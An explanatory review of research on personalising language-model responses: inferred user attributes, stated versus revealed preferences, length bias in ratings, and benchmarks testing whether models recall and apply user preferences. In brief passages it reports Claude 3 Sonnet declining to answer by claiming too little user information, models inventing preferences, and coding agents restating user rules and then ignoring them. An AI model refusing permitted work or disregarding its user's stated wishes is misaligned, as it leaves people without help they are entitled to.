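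In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B read the conversations of 47 real users from WildChat and 30 artificial users from CUPID and two other benchmarks. It listed attributes of each user, such as "user prefers bullet-points" or "user is a Java developer". The annotators saw the conversations and marked each of the 1,983 attributes as making sense, possibly making sense or not making sense. The share of attributes they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real users than for artificial users.

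Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the doubtful attributes by the reason for the doubt. Of these, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that a user "is learning French" from one translation request. Another 20% lacked evidence, and 16% came from mistaking details of the task for facts about the user. For example, a user who asked for a fictional cover letter was recorded as having five years of marketing experience.

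Many of these errors were easy to fix. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels and had the original model revise whatever the classifier flagged. In a trial with 250 attributes, the annotators' acceptance rate rose from 58% to more than 90%. But as with AlpsBench's labels, which also came from WildChat, acceptance shows only that a stranger found the attribute plausible.

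### People consider fewer attributes relevant

An accurate attribute may be irrelevant to a request. In the second stage, the researchers paired each of 41 requests from LIMA, a collection of instructions for training models, with attributes from four WildChat users. For 3,969 pairs, both annotators and models judged whether the attribute would change the response in any way, including its tone, examples or level of detail.

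Each annotator answered yes for about 20% of the pairs, while the five models answered yes for between 40% and 60%. In one pair, the user asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and the attribute was that the user is a creative individual. Before training on the annotators' labels, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, classed the attribute as relevant because the answer could include more examples or connect with creative work. After training, its reasoning was that the user wanted a basic definition, which would be the same for anybody.

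The annotators did not always agree. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of models agreed more closely, at 0.60, while a model and a person averaged only 0.30. The models' judgments of relevance are therefore closer to one another than to people's, and agreement among several models would not reveal this difference. The true gap may be even larger, because annotators could see the models' votes, which may have drawn some people towards them.

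Training also improved Qwen3-4B's agreement with annotators about which attributes were relevant. A majority of annotators agreed with 27% of the attributes it selected as relevant before training and 61% after. The best of the five larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 37% without this training.

These results suggest that an accurate description of a user can make a response worse by leading the model to use irrelevant details. If only two of ten true statements matter for a request and the model uses five, at least three irrelevant statements will affect the response. The longer a product stores information about its users, the more true but irrelevant statements the model has to leave out.

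### Writing from approved attributes

The researchers removed that difficulty in the third stage by giving each model only the attributes that most annotators had judged relevant. The model then wrote a personalised response, which annotators compared with a generic response from the same model, with the two in random order. They rated the pair separately for each attribute, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). Each of the three annotators gave 367 ratings across the 80 comparisons, for a total of 1,101.

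The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it could exceed 50% even if annotators preferred each kind of response equally often, and it does not show that most personalised responses were worse. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation, which suggests a small benefit rather than none.

The average score also varied between models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a little above the neutral point of 3. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B scored below it, so their responses were rated worse on average with approved information about the user than without it. Unlike the Llama models in PRISM-X, these models were all recent, so it is harder to attribute the weak results entirely to older models.

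Annotators gave almost identical ratings to responses with and without remarks announcing what the model knew about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The difference was 0.03 points. In the same study, such remarks raised some LLM judges' ratings much more than the annotators'.

The annotators were not the users whom the attributes described, and the requests came from LIMA rather than from those users. For each rating, an annotator had to imagine a person with a single known attribute making the request, then decide which answer that person would prefer. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of whether a response fits the attribute than of whether the user would like it. An annotator can see whether an answer suits a Java developer, but cannot know whether this developer wanted Java examples on this occasion. The annotators' ratings of the same responses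 were only moderately correlated, at 0.33. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. Balepur and colleagues took that approach in their study of AI research tools, asking users about reports that the system had personalised for them.

The majority vote in the second stage determined only whether an attribute was relevant. An attribute such as "is learning French" can be highly relevant to a request about holidays and still be false. The attributes used in the third stage had therefore been approved as relevant, but some may have been inaccurate.

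### What the two experiments leave open

PRISM-X used the right judges, because each participant rated replies meant for them, but its models were weak and limited to about 50 words per reply. Zhang and colleagues used much better models but had strangers judge the replies. Both studies found that written information about a user made little difference on average when the compared replies came from the same model. Neither found the large gains that true descriptions produced for artificial users on PRELUDE, PLUME and CUPID.

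This is evidence that an accurate description is not enough to produce a response that people prefer. Neither study compared accurate descriptions with inaccurate ones, so the results don't show that accuracy is unimportant. PRISM-X could have tested this by also giving each participant replies based on another participant's statement and profile. If people had liked those replies much less than the ones based on their own, accuracy would matter even though the accurate version only matched the generic model. If they had liked both equally, the descriptions would have made almost no difference. Hong and colleagues included such a condition by using scrambled profiles, but an evaluator judged the results on the users' behalf.

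An average near zero could also hide large benefits for some people and losses for others. In Hong and colleagues' study, the personalised response won 62.8% of comparisons for users whose profiles described them as expressive, and 38.1% for those who tended to give little response. PRISM-X cannot show whether real people differ in the same way, because each participant compared the prompted model with the others only four times.

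PRISM-X also did not measure whether the prompted replies followed the participants' statements. If a participant had asked for sources and disliked the reply, the model may have left the sources out, or it may have included two citations in a 50-word reply and left no room for the answer. The rating would be low in both cases, but a developer would need to fix a different problem in each, because only the second reply followed the participant's accurate description.

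## What users say they want and what they rate highly

A reply can match a participant's stated preferences and still get a low rating if those preferences leave out something the participant rates highly. Chen and colleagues tested how closely PRISM participants' survey priorities matched the scores they gave to 29,347 first replies.

The survey asked participants how important it was that a model be helpful, factual, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in line with their own values. Most people rated nearly all of these qualities as important. The averages out of 100 were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for good writing, and only alignment with one's own values was much lower, at 54. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's answers to show which qualities that person rated above the others.

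### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The analysis is a regression, which estimates how much the rating changes with each feature of a response when the other features stay the same:

rating = c + β₁·x₁ + β₂·x₂ + … + β₁₂·x₁₂ + m + d + error

The x values are features of the response, such as its length, and each β is the average weight participants gave to a feature. Each conversation has its own constant c. Suppose a generous participant scores four responses 90, 80, 70 and 60, and a harsh one scores four others 50, 40, 30 and 20. The constant accounts for the 40-point difference between them, and for anything else that affects all four responses equally, such as a difficult request, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The terms m and d account for the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen. Without m, length could appear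 to raise scores merely because a popular model tends to write long responses.

Chen and colleagues calculated twelve features from the text of each response. They designed seven to match the survey items. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted the numbers and capitalised words, and for "helpful and relevant" they measured how close the response was in meaning to the request. The other five, which had no counterpart in the survey, were length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

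### Length mattered most

Length was the feature most strongly related to ratings, but the survey had no question about it. The table shows how the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between responses to the same prompt.

| Feature | Change in rating | Matching survey item |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the request | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
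| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Good writing |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Safety |

These effects are modest, since scores within a typical conversation spanned 52 points. The weight on length fell to 1.84 in later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model.

The regression has no measure of correctness, so longer responses might have been better ones. Fradkin and colleagues included an LLM judge's accuracy score in their analysis of Arena votes. With that score held constant, a user with average tastes still chose a response one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. Length therefore seems to matter beyond accuracy, although it may be a proxy for other things readers value, such as examples. PRISM's replies were short, so the PRISM result may not apply to long ones.

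### What the stated priorities predicted

If people's statements describe what they reward, someone who puts helpfulness first should care more than others about relevance to the request. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on a feature depend on the person's stated priority:

weight for this person = β + γ·(stated priority)

Stated priority is measured in standard deviations of the person's own seven answers. For relevance, β is about 3.7 and γ is estimated at 0.69, so one more standard deviation of priority for helpfulness would raise the weight on relevance to about 4.4. If γ is zero, stated priority does not help predict the weight.

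Helpfulness showed the most consistent sign of a link between what users said they wanted and what they rated highly. Averaged over all seven qualities, γ was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Matching participants with their own survey answers did not do reliably better than matching them with randomly shuffled answers.

The researchers also measured the same qualities using participants' ratings, given after each conversation, of how factual, safe or creative their chosen response was. They averaged these ratings to give each model a score for each quality. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated the scores from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

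Stated priorities did predict how people responded to these reputations. People who put safety above other qualities, for instance, gave relatively higher scores to models that other people found safe. With all the measures in one regression, the average γ was 0.85 (standard error 0.23) for reputations and 0.00 for the text features. When the researchers tested reputations alone, the average was 0.93 with each priority matched to the reputation for the same quality, but −0.06 with each matched to the reputation for a different quality, so general quality does not explain the result.

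Such a stated priority could therefore help a developer choose between models, but it gives a model little guidance on what to write. If Maya ranks "factual and informative" first, she will probably be a little happier with a model that others find factual. Her ranking does not show whether she wants more figures, more names or just more words.

### Requests about length

Participants could also comment in their own words after each conversation. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers, and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones.

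Unlike the survey priorities, these requests were related to the weight on length. For each participant, the researchers took the share of their other conversations containing a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share containing a request for longer ones. An increase from 0 to 1 on this measure lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. But hardly anyone asks for shorter answers in every conversation, and a typical difference between participants lowered the weight by only 0.78 points.

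The relationship held, with a smaller coefficient of −3.50, when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. This is a stronger test because those comments cannot be reactions to the responses whose ratings the researchers were explaining. Participants' relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about how much weight they gave to length.

The detection rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent coder found, and the coder agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the rules flagged. Chen and colleagues also added this analysis after writing their plan, so it needs repeating on new data. Still, it suggests that to find out how long answers should be, a developer should ask users about length rather than whether they value informative answers.

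### Predicting the next choice

The relationship between what users say they want and how they rate responses can be real but too weak to be useful. To test this, Chen and colleagues predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a conversation left out of the analysis. A pooled model, which used features of the responses but no information about the person, was right 65.8% of the time. They then added personal information, one kind at a time, and separately tried a better pooled model.

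| What the researchers changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added survey priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Added survey priorities, linked to model reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Added the participant's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Added comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
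| Added taste for particular models, from other ratings | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Added demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Used a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

In 1,000 pairs, using the best personal information corrected about one prediction, while using the better pooled model corrected about eleven. PRISM-X also found a small gain from individual tuning.

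The result for written wishes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured how similar in meaning each response was to the participant's text. If someone writes "be concise", a response about conciseness would score higher than a concise one. A language model might make better use of the same text.

Weights learned from a person's other ratings slightly reduced the error in predicted scores. They did not improve the predicted order of the responses, which a system needs when it has to choose between two.

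### Why statements and ratings differ

Poor self-knowledge is the most familiar explanation. Psychologists have found that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of what should have mattered. PRISM participants also rated their reasons for choosing a response. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings closely followed how the participant had rated the response on the same quality (standardised association 0.55), but had almost no relation to measured differences in length (0.045) or in the matching text feature (0.031).

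This might mean that people do not notice what sways them, or that someone who picks a longer answer and says "it was informative" is describing its length in different terms. The requests about length also show that people have some insight into their tastes when they comment on a concrete feature. The close match between reasons and impressions should be read with some caution, because participants gave both at the end of the conversation and may have made them consistent.

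Some of the gap comes from poor measures. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual people found a response (0.01), while length was more closely related (0.09). A null result for that count is therefore weak evidence that people misreport how much they value facts. The stronger result for model reputations also suggests that poor measures contribute to the gap, but reputations are less noisy than measurements of a single response because each one averages many people's impressions. An intermediate measure, which combined all twelve text features to predict people's impressions, gave an average γ of 0.33, which the data could not reliably distinguish from the results for either the text features or the reputations. Chen and colleagues therefore accept that averaging may explain part of the difference.

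Participants gave more weight to length when their own prompt was long and when the topic was controversial. They also minded refusals less on controversial topics. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the estimated average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people and also 0.17 between one person's conversations.

If the variation follows a bell curve, these figures imply that about 9% of people favour shorter answers overall. Fradkin and colleagues arrived at the same percentage for Arena users. But shorter answers would be preferable in about 17% of conversations, many of them with people who usually rate longer answers higher. People who usually prefer shorter answers also sometimes want longer ones, as with Maya's sleeping bag.

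The remaining explanation is that about six conversations per person is too little data. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations at random into two halves and estimated the weights from each, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.02. A correlation this low could occur even if people had stable tastes. The researchers simulated participants with stable tastes, using the same number of conversations and differences between people as large as those they had estimated, and the correlation for length was only 0.04. Doubling the differences raised it to just 0.13.

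With six conversations per person, analysing thousands of conversations together can show that people differ, but not what any one person wants. Even the evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model. A method with fewer assumptions gave a range for differences in length preference that included zero.

### More choices from each person

More data per person should help if scarcity is the main problem. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected 100 choices from each of 60 readers. The readers first answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value in a text, such as rich characters or a gripping plot. They then chose between paired 150-word passages, mostly from novels, poems and online stories.

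Readers' tastes varied widely. Three readers judged each pair of passages, and their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some readers' stated tastes did match their choices. In one group of nine readers who made similar choices, all had said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and the passages they chose tended to have more suspense.

The table shows how often different methods predicted a reader's choice between two new passages. The first four methods use OpenAI's language model o4-mini to make the prediction. The survey answers include demographic details.

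| Information about the reader | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Five of the reader's choices | 56.5% |
| Survey answers and five choices | 59.2% |
| Survey answers | 61.4% |
| A written profile based on 90 choices | 61.4% |
| 90 choices, with a simple statistical model | 62.4% |
| 90 choices, with a fine-tuned language model | 75.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use, mainly because the fine-tuned model did much better. They suggest that the survey may have missed important tastes, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how stated preferences relate to choices, or that the two may contradict each other.

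However, the 75.7% is probably too high. The researchers trained the model in ten rounds, tested it on only ten pairs after each round and reported the best result. If ten models guessed at random on ten pairs, the best would get about 7.4 right on average. Successive rounds are much more alike than ten independent guesses, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could account for a large part of the lead. The simple statistical model did not have this advantage, and it predicted choices about as well as the survey answers did.

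It is also unclear how much the survey answers helped. Another method used them to adjust a model of what readers like in general, and it predicted new readers' choices 63.4% of the time. Some of that success must come from tastes that readers share, but Chung and colleagues did not report how often a model with no information about the reader would predict the same individual choices.

The same problem affects a smaller test in *Drift* by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025). They gave GPT-4 Turbo PRISM participants' self-descriptions and stated preferences, and asked it to predict their choices. It was correct about 57% of the time, which is better than chance, but Chen and colleagues' pooled model reached 65.8% on PRISM without any information about the person. The two tests used different pairs and methods, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the 57% result is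 not evidence that the descriptions helped. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that the model could have relied partly on general preferences, and they do not present the test as a full analysis.

Kim and colleagues' method uses people's choices between responses and ignores what they say they want. It measures how much more probable each response becomes when a small language model is told to be, for example, concise, emotional or old-fashioned. From this it calculates which of about 40 traits distinguish the responses a person chose from those they rejected. One participant said they used language models only for learning languages. Their choices favoured concise answers and went against old-fashioned English and proverbs, which seems sensible for a language learner. For another participant, 50 past choices were enough to predict about 70% of new ones. But the main PRISM tests covered only six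 people, selected because they had more than 50 choices each.

Some evidence suggests that far fewer choices may be enough for some users in some datasets, though apparently not in PRISM. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that its system, which predicts preferences from a person's past choices, was right 59.8% of the time on a set of Arena users when it had one past choice per user, and 72.7% with three. A fourth choice brought no further gain. On PRISM, the same system was right between 65% and 68% of the time, close to the pooled model's result.

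### Do people have different favourite models?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) reach a much stronger conclusion about individual differences, calling a single leaderboard "actively misleading for model selection". They ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 Arena users and compared each personal ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from wins and losses.

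If this were right, a benchmark that relied on average preferences would be nearly useless for predicting what one person likes. But the personal rankings are based on few votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) reports that one Arena release of 240,000 votes came from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three votes each. Gârbacea and colleagues kept only users with at least 25 votes, which left fewer than 1% of the people in their dataset. These users averaged 59 prompts each, and because every vote compares two models, each of the 20 models appeared about six times per user.

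A calculation shows how much noise this creates. Suppose that all users have exactly the same tastes, and that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 0.2. The expected correlation between one user's results and the true ones is then

0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.6

For a user with only 25 votes, it would be about 0.43. The spread of 0.15 is an assumption, but the calculation shows that personal rankings can look very different from the overall ranking even when everyone has the same tastes.

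Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models with Elo, a rating system from chess, and the average correlation rose from 0.04 with Bradley-Terry to 0.43. Both rankings used the same votes, so people's tastes cannot explain the change. The researchers suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences that Elo averages away. A simpler explanation is that Bradley-Terry is unreliable with so few votes. In its plain form, it gives a model that won its only comparison an unlimited strength, which ranks it above a model that won nine out of ten. Elo starts every model at the same rating and adds only 16 points for a win against an equally rated model, so a model with one vote stays near the middle.

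The paper's statistical checks do not settle the matter. Gârbacea and colleagues resampled the 115 users many times, which shows how precisely they know the average correlation but does not reduce the noise in each user's ranking. They do not report a better check, which would be to split each user's votes in half and see whether the halves give similar rankings, as Chen and colleagues did with feature weights. If a user's two rankings agreed with each other but not with the overall ranking, that would be good evidence of a personal taste.

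They do have one result that noise alone should not produce. A predictive model given the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than assuming the average ratings. But they tested it on 18 users and chose its design by its performance on those same 18, so the improvement is probably overstated. Even a real improvement could reflect what people ask about rather than what they like. Someone who asks only about history may favour a different LLM from someone who asks for code, even if both would favour the same LLM when asking the same questions.

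Fradkin and colleagues avoid ranking models from a few votes by deriving their artificial users' tastes from all the votes together. Some concrete features divide people much more than length does. The average user slightly prefers a response with a table, but 42% of users prefer the same response without one, and 46% dislike emoji. For 53% of the artificial users, the best of ten models was different from the best model for the average user.

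This supports the view that people have different favourites, but the differences are modest. Giving each artificial user their own best model instead of the same model for all produced a predicted win rate of 55%. Since 47% of the users would keep the same model, the others would prefer their own favourite's response about 59% of the time. When the system learned a user's tastes from 40 simulated votes, the overall win rate fell to 53%. Even these figures may be too high, because Arena votes mix lasting tastes with passing ones.

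## When a model has the preference and does not follow it

Some of the low ratings in PRISM-X may have gone to replies that ignored an accurate description. Other researchers have tested for this failure directly, mostly with artificial users.

Suppose a user tells an assistant about a seafood allergy and asks it weeks later which Japanese dishes to try. The assistant can fail at three points:

- Finding: the allergy is somewhere in a long history, but the model does not find it.
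- Applying: the model would mention the allergy if the user asked about it, but it does not connect the allergy with the request and recommends sushi.
- Carrying out: the model sets out to avoid seafood, then recommends miso soup, which cooks usually make with fish stock.

A compliance score does not distinguish between a model that fails to find a preference and one that has the preference but does not follow it, though the two failures need different fixes. A better search would help a model find a user's food allergy, but it would not stop a model that already has this information from recommending a soup that contains the allergen.

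### Questions whose obvious answer is wrong

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a question whose typical answer would violate it. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. A model that does not use the preference will therefore probably fail, whereas it might pass on an ordinary question by luck.

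The user reveals the preference at the start of the conversation and asks the question at the end. The researchers insert up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chat logs in between. Each preference comes in three versions: a plain statement, a choice among options that the assistant offers, and a passing remark in a conversation about something else.

Claude 3 Sonnet checks whether each response violates the user's preference, acknowledges it, invents a preference, and helps with the question. A response passes if it is helpful and does not violate the preference. In a manual check of 200 of these evaluations, 5% contained errors.

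The table shows the percentage of responses that passed when the user had stated the preference plainly. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The reminder is a one-sentence instruction, placed before the question, to consider the user's earlier preference. It does not repeat the preference.

| Model | 200 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 103,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens, with reminder | 103,000 tokens, with reminder |
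|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80 | 13 | 8 | 99 | 55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77 | 16 | 7 | 92 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 17 | – | 90 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 12 | – | 46 | – |

At 3,000 tokens, about ten turns of conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the preference 13% of the time without a reminder and 99% of the time with one. It could therefore find the preference and act on it, but usually didn't apply it unless reminded. At 103,000 tokens, the reminder raised the score only to 55%, which suggests that the model often could not find the preference. For most models, the best method was retrieval, which searches the conversation for the five exchanges most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt.

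Zhao and colleagues also tested newer models on one topic, restaurants for travellers. Without a reminder, GPT-4o (2024) passed 7% of the time after ten turns, GPT-4.1 (2025) 50% and o3 (2025) 71%. With a reminder, all three passed at least 98% of the time. After 300 turns, none of the seven models in this test passed more than 14% of the time without a reminder. With a reminder, pass rates ranged from 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for o1-preview.

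Reminders led some models to invent preferences, and sometimes led Claude 3 Sonnet to decline to answer on the grounds that it had too little information about the user. Some responses correctly acknowledged the preference and then recommended something that violated it.

Fine-tuning made reminders less necessary. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 80% of the topics, using responses it had written after a reminder. On the remaining topics, the trained model followed preferences without a reminder more often than the original model did with a reminder or retrieval. Since Mistral 7B had written its own training examples, the training probably taught it little about how to satisfy a preference and mainly taught it to do so without being reminded.

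PrefEval deliberately uses questions that a model would fail if it did not account for the user's preference, so its low scores do not mean that these models violated preferences in most everyday conversations.

### Less direct statements and longer histories

RealPref, the benchmark in *Towards Natural Personalization* (March 2026), varies how plainly users express their preferences. Each of its 100 artificial users has ten original preferences and three more that follow from them. For instance, a user who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Each of the 1,300 preferences has its own question.

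A user can express a preference in four ways. Someone who favours small guesthouses over chain hotels might say so directly, mention it while discussing a trip, imply it with a rhetorical question about identical rooms, or reveal it gradually through comments on several stays. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality.

With about 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored highest when the user had stated the preference directly. They scored lower when the preference came up within a wider conversation, and lower still when the user only implied it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did significantly better with direct statements than with the other forms, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent differences.

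As the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell significantly at every step. With the length fixed at 142,000 tokens, they also fell when more of the unrelated conversation came after the preference, so how far back the preference appeared mattered as well as length. Some other models' scores declined less, probably because those models seldom used the preferences even in short histories. A score that stays level as the history grows can therefore mean that the model ignored the preferences even when the history was short.

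The preferences were clear enough to understand. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered 95% of true-or-false questions about suitable recommendations when it saw only the conversations in which a user gradually revealed a preference. With 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 mini answered 82% of a sample of the same kind of question correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the loss must therefore have come from failing to find the relevant conversations among the others, or from failing to use them.

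The true-or-false format matters here because a model could often answer the multiple-choice questions without knowing the user's preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the right option 56% of the time without seeing any conversation, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all tend to contain it, so the right one stands out.

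A small additional test, with Qwen3-235B writing the answers, compared retrieval with Mem0, a system that extracts facts about the user from conversations and stores them. When users stated a preference directly, the awareness scores were almost equal, at 4.45 with retrieval and 4.48 with Mem0. When the preference emerged gradually, Mem0 scored 4.29 and retrieval 3.70, probably because no single exchange contains the whole preference. However, the awareness score depends mostly on whether an answer mentions the preference, and in Zhang and colleagues' study such mentions made almost no difference to people's ratings.

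### Preferences that the model has to infer

A model cannot follow a preference it has not worked out. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 artificial users who mostly reveal their preferences while doing something else. For example, one asks for help with an email that happens to mention what they like to eat.

In December 2025, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues found that variants of GPT-5 gave the personalised answer in 40% to 55% of cases (their abstract gives 37% to 48% for frontier models). Shortening the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens did not significantly improve the results, so they conclude that the models' main difficulty was interpreting the clues. That is plausible, but the text they removed was about coding and mathematics, which a model can easily tell apart from personal conversation. Removing 96,000 tokens of other personal details might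 have helped more.

The errors also suggest a problem with inference. Across six OpenAI models, accuracy was 49% for preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user and 33% for preferences that went against one. The models seem to have relied partly on these stereotypes. Reinforcement learning on similar examples raised the much smaller Qwen3-4B to 56% on open-ended questions, compared with 46% for GPT-5-Chat.

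A low score on PersonaMem-v2 is therefore weak evidence that a model has information about a user but does not use it. In PrefEval's short conversations, by contrast, the reminder worked, which showed that the models could find and interpret the preferences they had been violating.

### Testing recall and use of the same preference

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested recall and use separately, with 1,000 preferences from PersonaMem-v2. For a user with a pollen allergy, for example, they tested recall by asking the model whether the user has any seasonal allergies, and use by asking it for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. To pass the use test, the answer must take the allergy into account better than the same model's answer without any history.

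When users had stated their preferences directly, Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of them. It acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, though this was the highest rate among the 16 systems. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, acted on 16% of the preferences it could recall when it had the whole history in its prompt, and 55% when it used Mem0. Among the systems that gave GPT-4o-mini a separate memory, the rate was lowest for health and medical preferences, where a mistake could do the most harm.

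Feng and colleagues then took the 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it. They first added the original passage of conversation to the prompt. If the answer now passed, they blamed retrieval. If it still failed, they supplied the preference as a single sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". A pass then meant the model had failed to understand the passage, while another failure meant it could not apply the preference.

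| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 273 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Mentioned as a side detail | 168 | 11% | 70% | 19% |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 25% | 61% | 14% |
| All | 722 | 31% | 53% | 16% |

A system can fail to retrieve a preference it has just recalled, because retrieval depends on the request. A question about allergies resembles a stored note about an allergy, while a request for a picnic plan does not. A good score on direct questions can therefore overstate how often the preference will reach the model when it matters.

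The comprehension figure is probably too high, because putting a sentence about a pollen allergy next to a request for a picnic plan both states the preference and hints that it is relevant. In some of the cases in that column, the model may have understood the passage but failed to connect it to the request, which PrefEval's reminder would also have fixed.

### Results on newer models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as personal assistants in *Why Bother Me Again?*. Their benchmark, MemPABench, covers users' preferences for how an assistant behaves, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. The four simulated users are based on television characters, with names and places changed so that models could not recognise them. Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months and reveals preferences by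 reacting to what it does.

At each test point, the assistant chooses a setting, such as terse or detailed, and then responds. The researchers score the choice and the response separately. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the four models.

| What the assistant had to go on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory of the user | 49.6% |
| Retrieval from past messages | 49.9% |
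| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| A running file of notes, always in the prompt | 59.2% |

When the researchers supplied the true preference instead, every model chose correctly at least 96% of the time for every user.

Retrieval and Mem0 mostly failed at finding the preference. Li, Chen and colleagues inspected what the assistant had received before it chose. With retrieval, Mem0 and a similar system, this included a preference that applied to the situation in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file of notes. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. All the systems had stored the objection, but only the file of notes gave it to the assistant at the next such decision. Retrieval found the original reminder instead.

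Assistants choose almost perfectly when given the true preference, but this is weaker evidence about whether they would apply a preference unprompted. The benchmark makes the assistant pick from a list of settings for the behaviour being tested, which works much like a reminder.

Assistants still had difficulty carrying out the choice for some preferences. The five hardest of the 30 settings were terse replies, hidden reasoning, few alternatives and two ways of asking for missing information. In these five, supplying the true preference raised correct choices from 33% to 96%, but the share of responses that followed the preference well rose only from 24% to 59%. A response counted as following the preference well if Gemini 3.8 Flash scored it at least 4 out of 5. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section with three reasons for the date it had picked. In the other 25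 settings, 95% of responses with a correct choice followed the preference well.

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' default tendency to write too much and ask too few questions. Maya's preference for short answers is one of these difficult preferences, so an assistant given that preference may still send her the full washing instructions.

### Turning a preference into a check

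Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a programmer, provide some of the clearest evidence of models failing to apply or carry out a preference, because a program or a reader can often check the result. In *Getting Better at Working With You*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied corrections that an AI researcher had given to such agents over about two months. In 32 transcripts, they found 142 cases where an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. From these, they built 19 tasks with 29 checks, covering areas such as cleaning up files, following a workflow and keeping to a style.

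The task prompts did not mention the preferences. The researchers varied how the agent received them and averaged the results over six models.

| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the user's rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with conditions and automatic checks | 70.1% |

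Removing the irrelevant rules did not help. The one-point difference between giving agents only the relevant rules and giving them the full set is about two checks across all six models. In both conditions, the rules were in the prompt and agents still violated nearly half of the preferences, so the main explanation cannot be that they failed to find the rules in a long history. Agents often acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plan, then neglected it while working on the code.

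The last row of the table comes from the system that Zhou and colleagues were developing, now called TellOnce. Suppose the user has complained about leftover debugging files. As plain text, the rule tells the agent to remove temporary files before it stops. TellOnce turns the rule into three parts:

1. A condition for when the rule applies, in this case any task that may create temporary files.
2. An instruction, which goes into the agent's prompt.
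3. A check of the finished work for leftover files.

If the check fails, the system tells the agent what it found and makes it try again, up to three times in this experiment.

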